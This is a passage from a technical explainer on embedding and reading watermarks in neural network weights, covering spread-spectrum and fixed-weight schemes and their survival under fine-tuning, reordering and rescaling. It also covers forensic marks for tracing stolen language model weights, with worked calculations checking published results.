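As y rises, this function alternates between nearly 0 and nearly 1, in bands of width π/β that correspond to the two sets of values. Training follows the slope of the loss, so it requires this smooth function in place of the exact reading rule, which has only flat stretches and jumps. The parameter α controls how sharp the edges of the bands are.

Li and colleagues set both α and β to 10, which makes each band 0.31 wide, so any statistic is within 0.16 of a band that reads as the desired bit. With the sigmoid, a statistic of −8 has to rise to zero before it reads as a 1.

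They chose β by trial, embedding 1,024 bits in a layer of 576 averages. At β = 1, 4.7% of the bits were wrong after training. At β = 10, every bit was right and the test error was the lowest of the seven settings tried. At β = 30, the bands were so narrow that training failed to embed the message, and about half the bits were wrong.

For a fair comparison, they also tuned the steepness of the sigmoid in the older scheme. With the original steepness, they misread 7% of the bits and got a test error of 12.11%. Nagai and colleagues had reported a test error of 8.43% and no wrong bits for the same payload and layer size. So details of the training set-up can matter more than the choice between the two schemes.

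The table gives the results at the highest payloads for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The unmarked network's test error was 8.73%. Each cell shows the test error followed by the share of bits read wrongly.

| Averages | Bits | ST-DM | Uchida and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 7.63%, 0% | 8.90%, 0% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 7.96%, 0% | 8.05%, 15.7% |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 7.85%, 0% | 8.93%, 0% |
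| 1,152 | 2,400 | 8.22%, 0% | 8.22%, 12.5% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 7.64%, 0% | 8.60%, 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 8.65%, 0% | 8.25%, 11.9% |
| All three layers | 8,400 | 8.19%, 0% | 9.75%, 13.1% |

The older scheme fails in every row with more than two bits per average, as the geometric limit on sign conditions predicts. ST-DM exceeds this limit because each bit has many acceptable bands instead of a single half of the number line. The gain in payload is therefore well founded. The accuracy gain exceeds one percentage point in two of the single-layer rows, but it is less certain because these are single runs and the 7.63% comes from the same experiment that selected β.

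### How well ST-DM survives retraining

Li and colleagues concluded that ST-DM gives up almost no robustness. They found all the bits intact after 20 more epochs of training on CIFAR-10, and report the same after 120. When they retrained the network on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, 51% of ST-DM's 256 bits were wrong. The older scheme did only slightly better, with 42% wrong.

They also pruned the marked layer at random. Neither scheme lost a bit until they had removed 60% of the weights. At 70%, ST-DM misread 6.6% of the bits and the older scheme none, but by then both networks had a test error above 20%. ST-DM's robustness is surprising because removing 60% of the weights shrinks every statistic to about 40% of its size, which should move any statistic far from zero into a different band. Probably nearly all the statistics lay in the two bands next to zero, where ST-DM gives the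 same reading as the sign. Embedding only 256 bits in 2,304 averages leaves enough freedom to place the statistics there.

Two of the scheme's three designers later obtained much worse results. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) used the published code to mark DenseNet-40, another image classifier, with 128 to 1,024 bits. After they fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on 70% of its training data, between 46% and 53% of the ST-DM bits were wrong, so the message was lost. With Uchida and colleagues' scheme, between 6% and 27% of the bits were wrong, though up to 14% had been wrong before fine-tuning.

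The expanded paper, *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*, repeated the comparison on a larger DenseNet. Fine-tuning left 23% to 31% of the ST-DM bits wrong. The older scheme kept every bit of a 128-bit message and lost 5% of a 256-bit one, but at 1,024 bits it did slightly worse than ST-DM. After training on a new task, the bits recovered under either scheme were no more accurate than random guesses.

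ST-DM is so sensitive because its bands are narrow. With 2,304 averages and a key of standard normal numbers, a random change of only 0.0033 in each average typically shifts a statistic by 0.16, from the middle of a band to its edge. In Uchida and colleagues' experiment, the statistics reached almost 8, so a bit could survive a far larger shift. The later tests of this version of ST-DM contradict the survey by Li and colleagues, which had described methods like it as a way to raise the payload significantly without sacrificing robustness.

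### Writing the message before training

In Tondi, Costanzo and Barni's own scheme, a secret key selects some of the network's weights at random before training, and the owner sets them to values that already contain the message. Training then adjusts only the other weights. There is no host interference because the marked weights never had any other content.

Each bit gets S weights of its own, where S is the spreading factor. It plays the part of the spreading length R, except that no two bits share a weight, so a message of P bits uses S × P weights. For bit bᵢ, again +1 or −1, the key supplies S random numbers sⱼ, and the owner sets the weights to

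wⱼ = bᵢsⱼ.

The reader multiplies each weight by its sⱼ and adds the products. The sum is bᵢ Σ sⱼ², which always has the same sign as bᵢ. Since the bits do not overlap, there is no cross-code interference either.

The large payload depends on how strong these weights can be. In the worked example, curvature limited the strength of the pattern because the other weights stayed fixed, but here they are trained around the mark. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking* argues that an owner could in principle put a long message into a handful of enormous frozen weights, and that training would compensate for them. But an attacker would find such weights at once. The need to hide the marked weights therefore limits their size, while accuracy limits only their number.

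### Making the frozen weights look ordinary

In this scheme γ is the average absolute size of the marked weights. For a given γ, the owner wants their distribution to differ as little as possible from that of the unmarked weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Tondi and colleagues model the unmarked weights with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If a is the average absolute size of the unmarked weights, the divergence is

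D = ln(2a) + γ/a − h,

where h is the entropy of the marked weights, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The first two terms are fixed once the owner has chosen γ, so the least visible distribution is the one with the highest entropy. For a given average size, that is another Laplace distribution. Substituting its entropy gives

D = C − 1 − ln C, with C = γ/a.

γ is Cσ/√2, where σ is the standard deviation of the unmarked weights. At C = 1, the marked and unmarked weights follow the same distribution and D is zero. D rises to 0.09 at C = 1.5 and 0.31 at C = 2. A larger γ makes the mark stronger but also easier to find.

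The match was less exact in practice. At C = 1, the expanded paper reported divergences of 0.066 and 0.082 in two layers but 0.678 in a third, which is more than the formula gives for marked weights twice the normal size. The variances in that layer were close, at 0.00043 and 0.00049, so either the shapes of the distributions differed or the estimate was poor. An attacker who noticed a difference in shape would still have to work out which weights carried the message.

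### Payload, accuracy and transfer learning

The 2022 experiments used messages of up to 2,048 bits, and the expanded paper went up to 16,384. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The experimenters first trained the network on CIFAR-10, where the unmarked version had a test error of 5.1%. They then retrained all its weights, including the marked ones, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. A network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch had an error of 23.8%.

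| Bits | S | C | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error after retraining | Bits wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25 | 1 | 5.1% | 25.0% | 6 |
| 256 | 50 | 1 | 5.2% | 24.8% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 1 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 11 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 1.5 | 5.1% | 27.2% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 1 | 5.2% | 24.2% | 1 |
| 4,096 | 150 | 1 | 5.3% | 24.4% | 0 |
| 16,384 | 250 | 1 | 5.2% | 24.8% | 171 |
| 16,384 | 400 | 1 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 0 |

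In the last row, the owner has frozen 6.6 million weights, more than half of the network, at random values with no loss of accuracy on the original task. After retraining on CIFAR-100, however, the error was 29.4%, almost five percentage points higher than with S = 250. A customer who retrains the network for a new task may therefore notice the mark, although someone using it for the original task would not.

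A message of a given length takes up a larger share of a smaller layer. In XceptionNet, trained to distinguish photographs of faces from computer-generated ones, 1,024 bits with S = 18 took up between a third and 70% of each of four layers. The test error rose from 0.55% to 4.4%, but it was at most 1.3% with fewer frozen weights.

In the ResNet-18 experiments, ten more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on 70% of the original data left every bit correct at every payload. Fine-tuning XceptionNet damaged only the message without spreading, which used a single weight per bit and had 6% of its bits wrong afterwards. But in a 2022 experiment with 1,024 bits and S = 6 in a traffic-sign network, fine-tuning on the original data did more damage than retraining on CIFAR-10, leaving 9.7% of the bits wrong rather than 0.1%.

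A short calculation shows how S and C contribute to robustness. If retraining adds random changes of size τ to the marked weights, the detection margin is

d = C√S · σ/τ.

For 1,024 bits at S = 25, the 11 errors correspond to a margin of about 2.3. The formula then predicts margins of 3.3 for S = 50 and 3.5 for C = 1.5, or less than one expected error in each case. There was one error in the first case and none in the second. A margin of 2.3 also implies that the changes were about twice as large as the original weights, so this was a severe test. The formula does not explain the results for the longest messages. It predicts no errors at S = 250, but there were 171, perhaps because the extra layers changed more.

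The message also survived compression better than the network did. Removing the smallest weights first left every bit correct up to 60% removal, and errors appeared only when the network had become useless. Rounding the weights to four bits caused no bit errors, although it raised the network's test error to around 50% or more.

### Finding and removing strong weights

The expanded paper uses greedy residuals, a scheme by Liu, Weng and Zhu, to show the danger of embedding a message too strongly. Their training loss puts the message into the largest weights of the first layer and makes those weights larger. The message survives retraining at payloads of 128 and 256 bits, but the layer's histogram has visible peaks at large values. In the test, attackers removed the message by setting every weight above 0.15 in that layer to zero, then restored the network's accuracy with about a quarter of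 an epoch of training. Against the fixed-weight scheme at C = 1, they had to remove so many weights that restoring accuracy took as much work as training from scratch.

This attack uses only the size of the weights. Tondi and colleagues leave for future work attacks that try to identify frozen weights by their effect on the output, or that write a second message over the first. The 2025 journal version of the expanded paper still lists both as open problems.

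Later work also fixes the marked weights but makes them robust in a different way. *WaterMAS* (2025) leaves these weights unchanged and makes the loss more sensitive around them, so that a strong attack on the mark should also harm the network. This reverses the worked example's preference for weights with low curvature. A message written before training does not have to disturb a finished network, so high curvature can protect it. An earlier scheme of this type by Tartaglione and colleagues survived fine-tuning and rounding but, according to the expanded paper, did not survive transfer to a new task.

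### What each scheme requires of the owner

ST-DM changes the training loss, so the owner must calculate the extra term at every step. The fixed-weight scheme leaves the loss unchanged and only skips updates to the marked weights. It takes more preparation, because the owner needs the standard deviation of the weights in an unmarked network for the same task before choosing γ. The owner also cannot add the message to a finished network, because the other weights have to adapt to it. Each customer's copy would therefore need a full training run, whereas fine-tuning might be enough with ST-DM, as it was for Uchida and colleagues.

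Neither reader needs the original weights. For ST-DM, the owner stores a seed for the key matrix, the location of the marked layer and the value of β. The fixed-weight reader needs S and a seed for the positions and random numbers, but not γ, because it uses only the sign of the sum. Rescaling all the weights therefore doesn't affect it, but would move ST-DM's statistics out of their bands. Malvar and Florencio preferred improved spread spectrum to methods that quantise for the same reason. But the fixed-weight reader must find millions of individual weights in their exact positions, while ST-DM's averages tolerate a reordering of the layer's filters.

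Increasing the embedding strength has different drawbacks in each scheme. In ST-DM it requires wider bands, which move the statistics further during training and leave less room for a long message. With fixed weights, the owner can raise γ, which sacrifices secrecy, or raise S, which freezes more of the network. A higher γ may also make the network harder to adapt. In two of the three ResNet-18 settings tested at C = 1.5, the error on CIFAR-100 was about two percentage points higher than at C = 1, and in the third it was slightly lower.

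## When a model's weights are reordered or rescaled

A correlation reader multiplies each weight by the chip at the same position in the code. If someone moves a weight to another position, the reader multiplies it by the wrong chip, and its share of the signal turns into noise. Networks are easy to rearrange this way because many arrangements of the same weights compute the same outputs.

If a fraction f of the marked weights stays in place, only those weights still contribute to the signal, which falls from γR to fγR. The moved weights add about as much random variation as before, so the blind margin falls from d to about f·d. In the worked example, where d was 5, leaving 40% of the weights in place gives a margin of 2, and about one bit in 44 is wrong. If no weights stay in place, the margin is about zero and the reader can only guess.

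Reference-based extraction loses its advantage even faster. Where a weight has moved, subtracting the stored original leaves the difference between two unrelated weights, which has twice the variance of the host weights. In the worked example, moving 10% of the weights lowers the margin from 100 to 10, and moving 60% lowers it to 1.8. An owner with a stored copy therefore must restore the original order before subtracting.

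### Changes that leave the outputs alone

In a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is

W₂φ(W₁x),

where φ is the simple function that each hidden neuron applies to its sum. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column, reorders the neurons. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and reverses the reordering. Since φ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before or after it makes no difference, and the new output is

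W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x).

The next table shows a network with three hidden neurons. The owner has written a 1 into the nine incoming weights with a gain of 0.02.

| Neuron | Original weights | Code | Marked weights | Sum for input (1, 2, 1) | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 | +, −, − | 0.32, −0.12, 0.18 | 0.26 | 2 |
| B | −0.20, 0.40, 0.10 | −, −, + | −0.22, 0.38, 0.12 | 0.66 | 1 |
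| C | 0.10, 0.20, −0.30 | +, +, − | 0.12, 0.22, −0.32 | 0.24 | −1 |

All three sums are positive, so a φ that only replaces negative sums with zero leaves them unchanged. The output is 2 × 0.26 + 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.94. If somebody stores the neurons in the order C, A, B and moves their outgoing weights with them, the output is still 0.94, but the owner reads a different bit. In the original order, subtracting the original weights and correlating with the code gives 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which the owner reads as a 1. In the new order, the same calculation gives −0.46, which the owner reads as a 0.

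Language models can be changed in more ways without affecting their outputs. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) lists these changes for transformers. Besides the hidden neurons, one can reorder the attention heads, which are parallel units that relate the words of a text to one another. One can also reorder the coordinates of the vectors that represent words inside the model, as long as every layer uses the same new order.

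Rescaling is a second kind of change. A transformer's normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by a learned gain and pass the result to a weight matrix. Multiplying a gain by 10 and dividing the matching weights by 10 leaves the outputs the same. If the marked weights are multiplied by various factors s, the signal grows with the average of s and the noise with its root mean square, so the blind margin becomes

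d · mean(s)/rms(s).

Fernandez and colleagues used random scaling factors between 0.1 and 10, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. These would lower a blind margin of 5 to 3.3. Negative factors reduce the margin more. If half the weights change sign, the two halves of the signal cancel and the margin is zero.

The third change affects attention. Each head multiplies a word's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by a matrix W_K to get a key, then takes the dot product of one word's query with another's key. This depends only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so anyone can multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by a matching one that cancels it without changing the model's output. Many current models mark a word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates (rotary embeddings), and there the extra matrix can only rotate and scale the same pairs. Rotating a pair by an angle θ leaves a fraction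 cos θ of the signal in place and turns the rest into noise, so the margin is d times the average of cos θ. Rotating every pair by 60 degrees halves the margin, and random angles reduce it to about zero.

### Matching neurons to a stored copy

An owner who has kept a copy of the weights can undo the reordering. In TATTOOED, Pagnotta and colleagues compare every neuron in the stored layer with every neuron in the suspect layer by cosine similarity. This is the correlation of the two lists of weights divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. For the three-neuron network the similarities are:

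| Stored neuron | Suspect position 1 | Suspect position 2 | Suspect position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | **1.00** | −0.47 |
| B | 0.17 | −0.53 | **1.00** |
| C | **1.00** | −0.32 | 0.11 |

The large entries show that A has moved to position 2, B to position 3 and C to position 1. When the owner moves them back, the reading returns to 0.18. In a deeper network, restoring one layer also restores the order of the next layer's inputs, so the owner works through the layers one at a time, starting from the input.

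Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same positive factor leaves their cosine similarity to the original weights at 1. The owner can calculate that factor from the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths, then divide by it to undo the rescaling. The owner can also estimate a rotation by least squares, because thousands of weights share each angle.

Matching neurons to their originals should normally still work after changes large enough to break the other steps in reading the message. For neurons with 1,000 random weights each, unrelated neurons have similarities of about ±0.03, and the best of 1,000 wrong candidates reaches only about 0.1. If later changes add noise of size τ to weights of size σ, the similarity of the right candidate falls to about 1/√(1 + τ²/σ²). In the worked example, changes of 0.022 per weight leave it at 0.92. Noise three times as large as the weights would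 leave it at 0.32, still well above the best wrong candidate.

Real layers are less uniform. In *Find the Lady* (2023), De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues permuted one layer in each of nine networks, altered the networks further and counted how many neurons they could return to their original positions using cosine similarity. They recovered every neuron in every network after fine-tuning for up to a tenth of the original training time. The following table shows some of the harder cases. Noise is in multiples of the layer's standard deviation. For YOLO-v5n, an object detector, the error is 100% minus its average precision.

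| Network | Change | Neurons matched | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Noise of 7 | 99.9% | 10.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Noise of 7 | 57% | 23.9% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Rounding to 2 bits | 32% | 23.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Pruning of 99% | 81% | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| YOLO-v5n | Noise of 1 | 76% | 48.7% | 79.0% |
| YOLO-v5n | Pruning of 91% | 66% | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In most cases the network fails before the matching does. The exception is YOLO, in the last row, where matching loses a third of the neurons while the network works almost as well as before. De Sousa Trias and colleagues pruned only the permuted layer in that test, and connections that bypass the layer kept the network working. When they pruned the whole network, YOLO behaved more like the others. Matching is also unreliable for neurons with few incoming weights and for near-duplicates. Partial matching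 still helps, because the f·d rule applies to the result. With 66% of a layer's neurons in the right place, a blind reader keeps about 66% of the margin from that layer.

Two simpler methods of recovering the neurons' original order failed. Sorting neurons by the norm of their weight vectors is unreliable because some norms differ by only about 0.00001, so slight rounding can reorder them. Ranking neurons by their responses to a specially learned input placed only 10% of them correctly after 1% more training.

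The method cannot detect when somebody rescales a neuron without compensating in the next layer, because the similarity stays at 1 even though the network's behaviour changes. In one demonstration, a vision model altered in this way no longer detected pedestrians. De Sousa Trias and colleagues therefore compare the lengths as well.

Realignment also helps with marks trained into the weights. Reordering the marked layer's own filters does not change the averages that Uchida and colleagues use, but reordering the previous layer's filters changes the order of those averages. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found that permutation destroyed the correlation in a mark of this type and that realignment restored it.

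### Marks in quantities that do not change

A designer can choose a mark that survives rearrangement. Fernandez and colleagues instead used the rearrangement itself as the message. For each block of the model, the owner picks one of 256 secret permutations, which stores eight bits. To read them, the owner applies each permutation to the original weights and finds the one that best matches the marked block. Marking a 7-billion-weight model with 512 bits took 3.5 seconds, and every bit survived fine-tuning and the pruning of half the weights. But a user who knows the method can apply new permutations without degrading the model. The owner could then still recognise the model as a copy but not trace who leaked it.

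Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, instead tie the mark to the product W_QW_Kᵀ, which rotation inside the attention layer does not change. Their mark goes into the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The owner picks a few tokens and multiplies each one's row e by the product from the first attention layer, giving

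a = eW_QW_Kᵀ.

The printed algorithm gives a single number for *a*, but the next step needs a whole row, so *a* is most likely a row. Multiplying *a* by another token's row gives an attention score between the two tokens. Reordering the model's coordinates reorders both rows in the same way, so the score stays the same.

The owner then chooses 50 other tokens and adjusts a few entries in each one's row so that the row's product with a is zero. For example, if a is (2, 1, 4) and the row is (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the product is 1.2. Changing the last entry to −0.2 makes it zero. In the real scheme, the owner solves t such equations for t entries in each marked row, with t between 5 and 20. Secret permutations determine which entries change. To keep the solved values from standing out, the owner divides them by a scale factor, typically 1,000, before storing them.

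To read the mark, the owner recalculates *a* from the suspect model, multiplies the marked entries by 1,000 and checks whether the products are close to zero. A row passes if its result is closer to zero than most results from random permutations of that row. When the threshold is the lowest 20%, at least 30 of the 50 rows must pass. With 100,000 users, the chance that any wrong user's key passes is 0.007%, according to the scheme's paper.

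Guo and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B, and detected the mark every time in unaltered copies. Llama's average score on ten benchmarks was 65.56 before marking and 65.58 after. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, 76% to 100% of the rows still passed in the single-user version, which requires 60%. Rounding to four bits left detection at 100%, except for Gemma in the multi-user version, where it was 84%. When eight users averaged their copies of Llama to blur the marks, the owner could still identify all eight under one choice of settings.

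The printed procedure suggests a less favorable explanation for these results. Each random permutation puts t ordinary weights in the positions that the reader multiplies by 1,000, so the products are very large. Llama's rows have 4,096 entries. If ten marked entries were zero, the result would be smaller than about 99% of the random ones, whether or not the equations held. At this scale, the test therefore mainly checks that the secret positions contain unusually small weights. That would explain why the mark survived four-bit rounding, even though the reader also multiplies the rounding errors by 1,000.

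The scheme also depends on order more than its name implies. The secret permutations refer to particular coordinates, so the reader first has to restore the coordinates' order using cosine similarity with the original embeddings. Guo and colleagues list permutation, scaling and invertible matrices among the attacks that the mark resists, but report no measurements for them. Their analysis of scaling uses a single factor for a whole matrix. Fernandez and colleagues scale each coordinate separately, which would change a unless the reader included the normalisation gains in the product. A code spread over the attention scores, with the gains included, would need no realignment, because the model's vocabulary fixes the order of the tokens.

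### Reordering as a defence

Spread codes can also carry unwanted payloads in models that people share online. A user can disrupt such a payload without first detecting it, by reordering the downloaded weights. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) did this in *NeuPerm* with four image classifiers and the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Three classifiers kept exactly the same accuracy, and the fourth lost 0.002 percentage points. Llama's score on a question-answering test went from 18.09 to 18.01, well within the variation between runs. Random noise strong enough to disrupt the payloads destroyed the classifiers' accuracy.

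Their measurements also test the f·d rule. In Llama, reordering moved 889 million of 1.5 billion weights, so the rule predicts that 41% of the margin remains. Across nine payloads, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 8.7 decibels on average, which leaves 37% if they define the ratio as TATTOOED does. In the classifiers, moving up to 40% of the weights did not stop the payloads, and the rule predicts that at least 60% of the margin remains in those cases. The rule is less accurate for ResNet-50, where it predicts 20% but the measured figure was 7% or less.

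Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, extended the defence to every weight matrix of a language model by also reordering the coordinates that all the layers share. In tests on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, their method neutralised known types of hidden payload in three parts of the network in every trial. Gilkarov and Dubin's method never reached payloads in the embeddings and failed against spread-code payloads in the attention layers in 23% of trials. TinyLlama's attention layers have only four blocks to reorder, and 7 of the 24 possible orders leave at least two blocks where they were. Wood and Stringer avoid this by using only derangements, which are permutations that move every item.

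The table shows the side effects of reordering, measured by running the original and reordered models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. It gives the worst of five random reorderings, with a mild form of 8-bit rounding for comparison. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities of the original and altered models.

| Model | Change | Same most likely next token | Divergence |
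|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Reordering | 98.69% | 0.0006 |
| TinyLlama | 8-bit rounding | 97.60% | 0.0021 |
| Mistral 7B | Reordering | 98.61% | 0.0019 |
| Mistral 7B | 8-bit rounding | 98.43% | 0.0010 |

In exact arithmetic there would be no difference, but computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision, the most likely token was the same everywhere and the divergence almost vanished.

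### Why a stored copy matters

A derangement, which is a reordering that leaves no weight in place, disrupts a legitimate watermark in the same way as it disrupts a payload. The margin falls to zero for a blind reader, who doesn't have the original weights. An owner who has them can match the neurons and recover the full margin.

The blind reader cannot try every order. By Wood and Stringer's figures, 4,096 coordinates have about 2 to the power of 43,250 possible orders, a number with some 13,000 digits. The mark is also too weak to reveal the right order. Suppose the million weights of the worked example belong to 1,000 neurons with 1,000 weights each. With a stored copy, the right match for a neuron stands out by about √1,000, or 32 standard deviations. For a reader who knew the message and had only the pattern, which is 5% as large as the weights, the right match would stand out by only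 1.6 standard deviations, while the best wrong match would typically reach more than 3.

The stored copy can be the marked version. An owner can align a suspect model with it and then read the message blindly, which restores the margin of 5. But the copy needs a reliable date, for the same reason the "original" does in reference-based extraction. A forger who could freely choose the order of the 1,000 neurons could arrange them to match an invented code and then read a false 100-bit message with a margin of about 9.

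## A forensic mark in one layer of a language model

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model made public by an employee of a business partner, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for a similar problem, in which an intruder copies the weights from the developer's servers. The mark records a time and a place, such as a data centre, so that a developer who later finds the stolen model can tell when and where the theft happened.

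The scheme adds spreading codes to finished weights, as TATTOOED does, but it reads them blindly, and the experiments mark only one weight matrix.

### From a record to 640 codes

The record is 128 bits long. A timestamp, usually stored as a count of seconds since 1970, needs about 32 of them, which leaves room to identify a server. The program appends 319 zeros to bring the record to 447 bits. A BCH code, the type of error-correcting code mentioned in the worked example, adds 64 check bits to make a 511-bit codeword. The program then appends another 129 zeros to make a 640-bit payload P.

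The program adds all 640 bits to a secret, random selection of R weights from the layer, using the rule from the worked example. The appended zeros also count as bits, so the program subtracts their codes from the weights as it does for any other zero.

The marked matrix is the down-projection in layer 27, which is the 28th layer because numbering starts at zero. In each layer of a transformer, a block of hidden neurons follows the attention heads, and the down-projection turns their outputs back into a vector for the next layer. Brown and colleagues do not name the model in this test. If it had 28 layers, as several Qwen2.5 models do, they marked the last one. Nagai and colleagues had advised marking layers near the input, where fine-tuning changes the weights least.

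### A gain of six standard deviations

After trying several settings, Brown and colleagues chose

γ = 6σ/√R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Every bit uses all R weights, so the signal in its correlation statistic is γR, or 6σ√R. The host interference has a standard deviation of σ√R. The signal is therefore six times the host noise, whatever the size of the layer or the number of selected weights.

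The other 639 codes add some noise of their own. With this gain, the general formula for the detection margin becomes

d = 6/√(1 + 23,004/R),

where 23,004 is 36 × 639. The margin is close to 6 if R is in the hundreds of thousands or more, but it falls quickly once R is below about 20,000. The relative perturbation of the selected weights is

ρ = 6√(640/R), or about 152/√R.

The paper gives no value for R, describing it only as much smaller than the number of weights in the layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the down-projection has 1,536 × 8,960 weights, or about 13.8 million, based on the dimensions listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

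| Selected weights (R) | Share of the layer | Relative perturbation (ρ) | Margin (d) | Expected bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 million | 100% | 4.1% | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1.38 million | 10% | 13% | 5.9 | 1 in 750 million |
| 138,000 | 1% | 41% | 5.6 | 1 in 70 million |
| 13,800 | 0.1% | 129% | 3.7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 215% | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | 0.02% | 304% | 1.9 | 3% |

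Choosing fewer weights makes each change larger, but the sum of the squared changes stays at about 23,000σ². Averaged over the whole layer, the perturbation is 4.1% in every row. The square law, which holds only for small changes, therefore predicts the same expected harm to the model in every row. With the GPT-2 curvature from the worked example and σ = 0.05, it predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0004. In the bottom rows, the pattern is larger than the weights that carry it, so the law can't be relied on there.

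### Keeping the pattern off the gradient

Before adding the pattern δ to the weights, the program removes the part of it that lies along a gradient. It passes 2,048 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, through the layer and computes the gradient g for the selected weights. It then replaces δ with

δ − (g·δ/‖g‖²)g,

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of g's entries. The result is orthogonal to g.

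For example, suppose there are four weights, the code is (+1, −1, +1, +1) in units of some small gain, and g is (2, 0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 2 and ‖g‖² is 6, so the program subtracts a third of g from the code. The result is (0.33, −1, 0.67, 1.33), whose dot product with g is zero. Its correlation with the code is 3.33, down from 4, so the projection removes a sixth of the signal. With thousands of weights the loss would be negligible.

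The projection should reduce the harm to the model because g·δ is the first-order term in the expansion of the loss. That term averages to zero over many random patterns, but an owner embeds only one, for which it could be positive. The projection makes this term zero for the chosen text, leaving only the curvature term.

The same condition should slow the mark's erosion during fine-tuning. A step of plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of g from the weights, so their correlation with the whole pattern changes by that multiple of g·δ, which is zero. Fine-tuning that followed g exactly would leave the mark's overall strength unchanged.

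The projection probably gives little protection in practice, because a random pattern is already almost orthogonal to any given gradient. On average only 1/R of the pattern's squared length lies along g, so with 1.38 million selected weights the projection removes less than a millionth of it. The projection also protects only the sum of the 640 signals. Individual codes can still overlap with g, so a training step can weaken one bit while strengthening another. Later training will not follow g exactly either, because other text produces other gradients and optimisers such as Adam rescale them. Brown and colleagues report no comparison with an unprojected mark, so we cannot tell from their results whether the projection helped.

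A stronger version would use directions that fine-tuning cannot change at all. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning* that such directions exist in a convolutional layer when its input contains only low frequencies. Gradient descent then leaves certain frequency components of the filters unchanged, so the owner can put the mark in those components.

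### The fine-tuning test

Embedding took 0.1 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor, with the weights and text already in memory. A server could therefore write a new record each time it loads the model, but it would have to start from clean weights to keep old patterns from accumulating.

To test the mark, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens from Magpie, a collection of instructions and answers, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. The bit error rate before error correction stayed below 3%. The signal-to-noise ratio barely changed during training, and the BCH decoder recovered all 128 bits of the record.

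The paper attributes this recovery to the low error rate, but whether that explanation is right depends on how many errors the code can correct.

### Seven errors in 511 bits

A BCH encoder treats the bits of a codeword as the coefficients of a polynomial. It sets the check bits so that the polynomial equals zero at certain points of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. For a code that corrects seven errors, there are 14 such points. The decoder evaluates the received polynomial at the same points and accepts the word if every value is zero. If not, it can solve for the positions of the errors, because the values depend only on those positions, not on the message. It then flips the bits there.

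In the lecture notes *BCH Codes*, Han works through an example using a code of length 15 that corrects up to three errors. The received word has 1s at positions 2 and 7 and 0s everywhere else. The decoder computes six values from this word, finds that errors at positions 2 and 7 account for all six, and restores a word of 15 zeros.

At length 511, each additional error that the code can correct costs up to nine check bits. Seven errors need 63 and eight need 72. Han's table accordingly gives a code with 448 message bits that corrects seven errors and one with 439 that corrects eight. Brown and colleagues' code, with 447 message bits and 64 check bits, is not in the table, but it falls between these two and guarantees the correction of only seven. (Storing 63 check bits in whole bytes takes 64, which may be where the unusual size comes from.)

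Seven errors in 511 bits is 1.4%. At a raw error rate of 3%, a codeword would contain about 15 errors on average, and seven or fewer only about once in 70 attempts. For decoding to succeed 99% of the time, the rate must be about 0.6% or less. A rate "below 3%" could be low enough, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the message can be recovered.

The bound is also strangely high. At a margin of 6, the expected error rate is one bit in a billion, so a 640-bit payload should have no errors.

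### What could explain the gap

If there were no errors, Brown and colleagues would have had good reason to report zero, though 3% may be a cautious way of describing that result.

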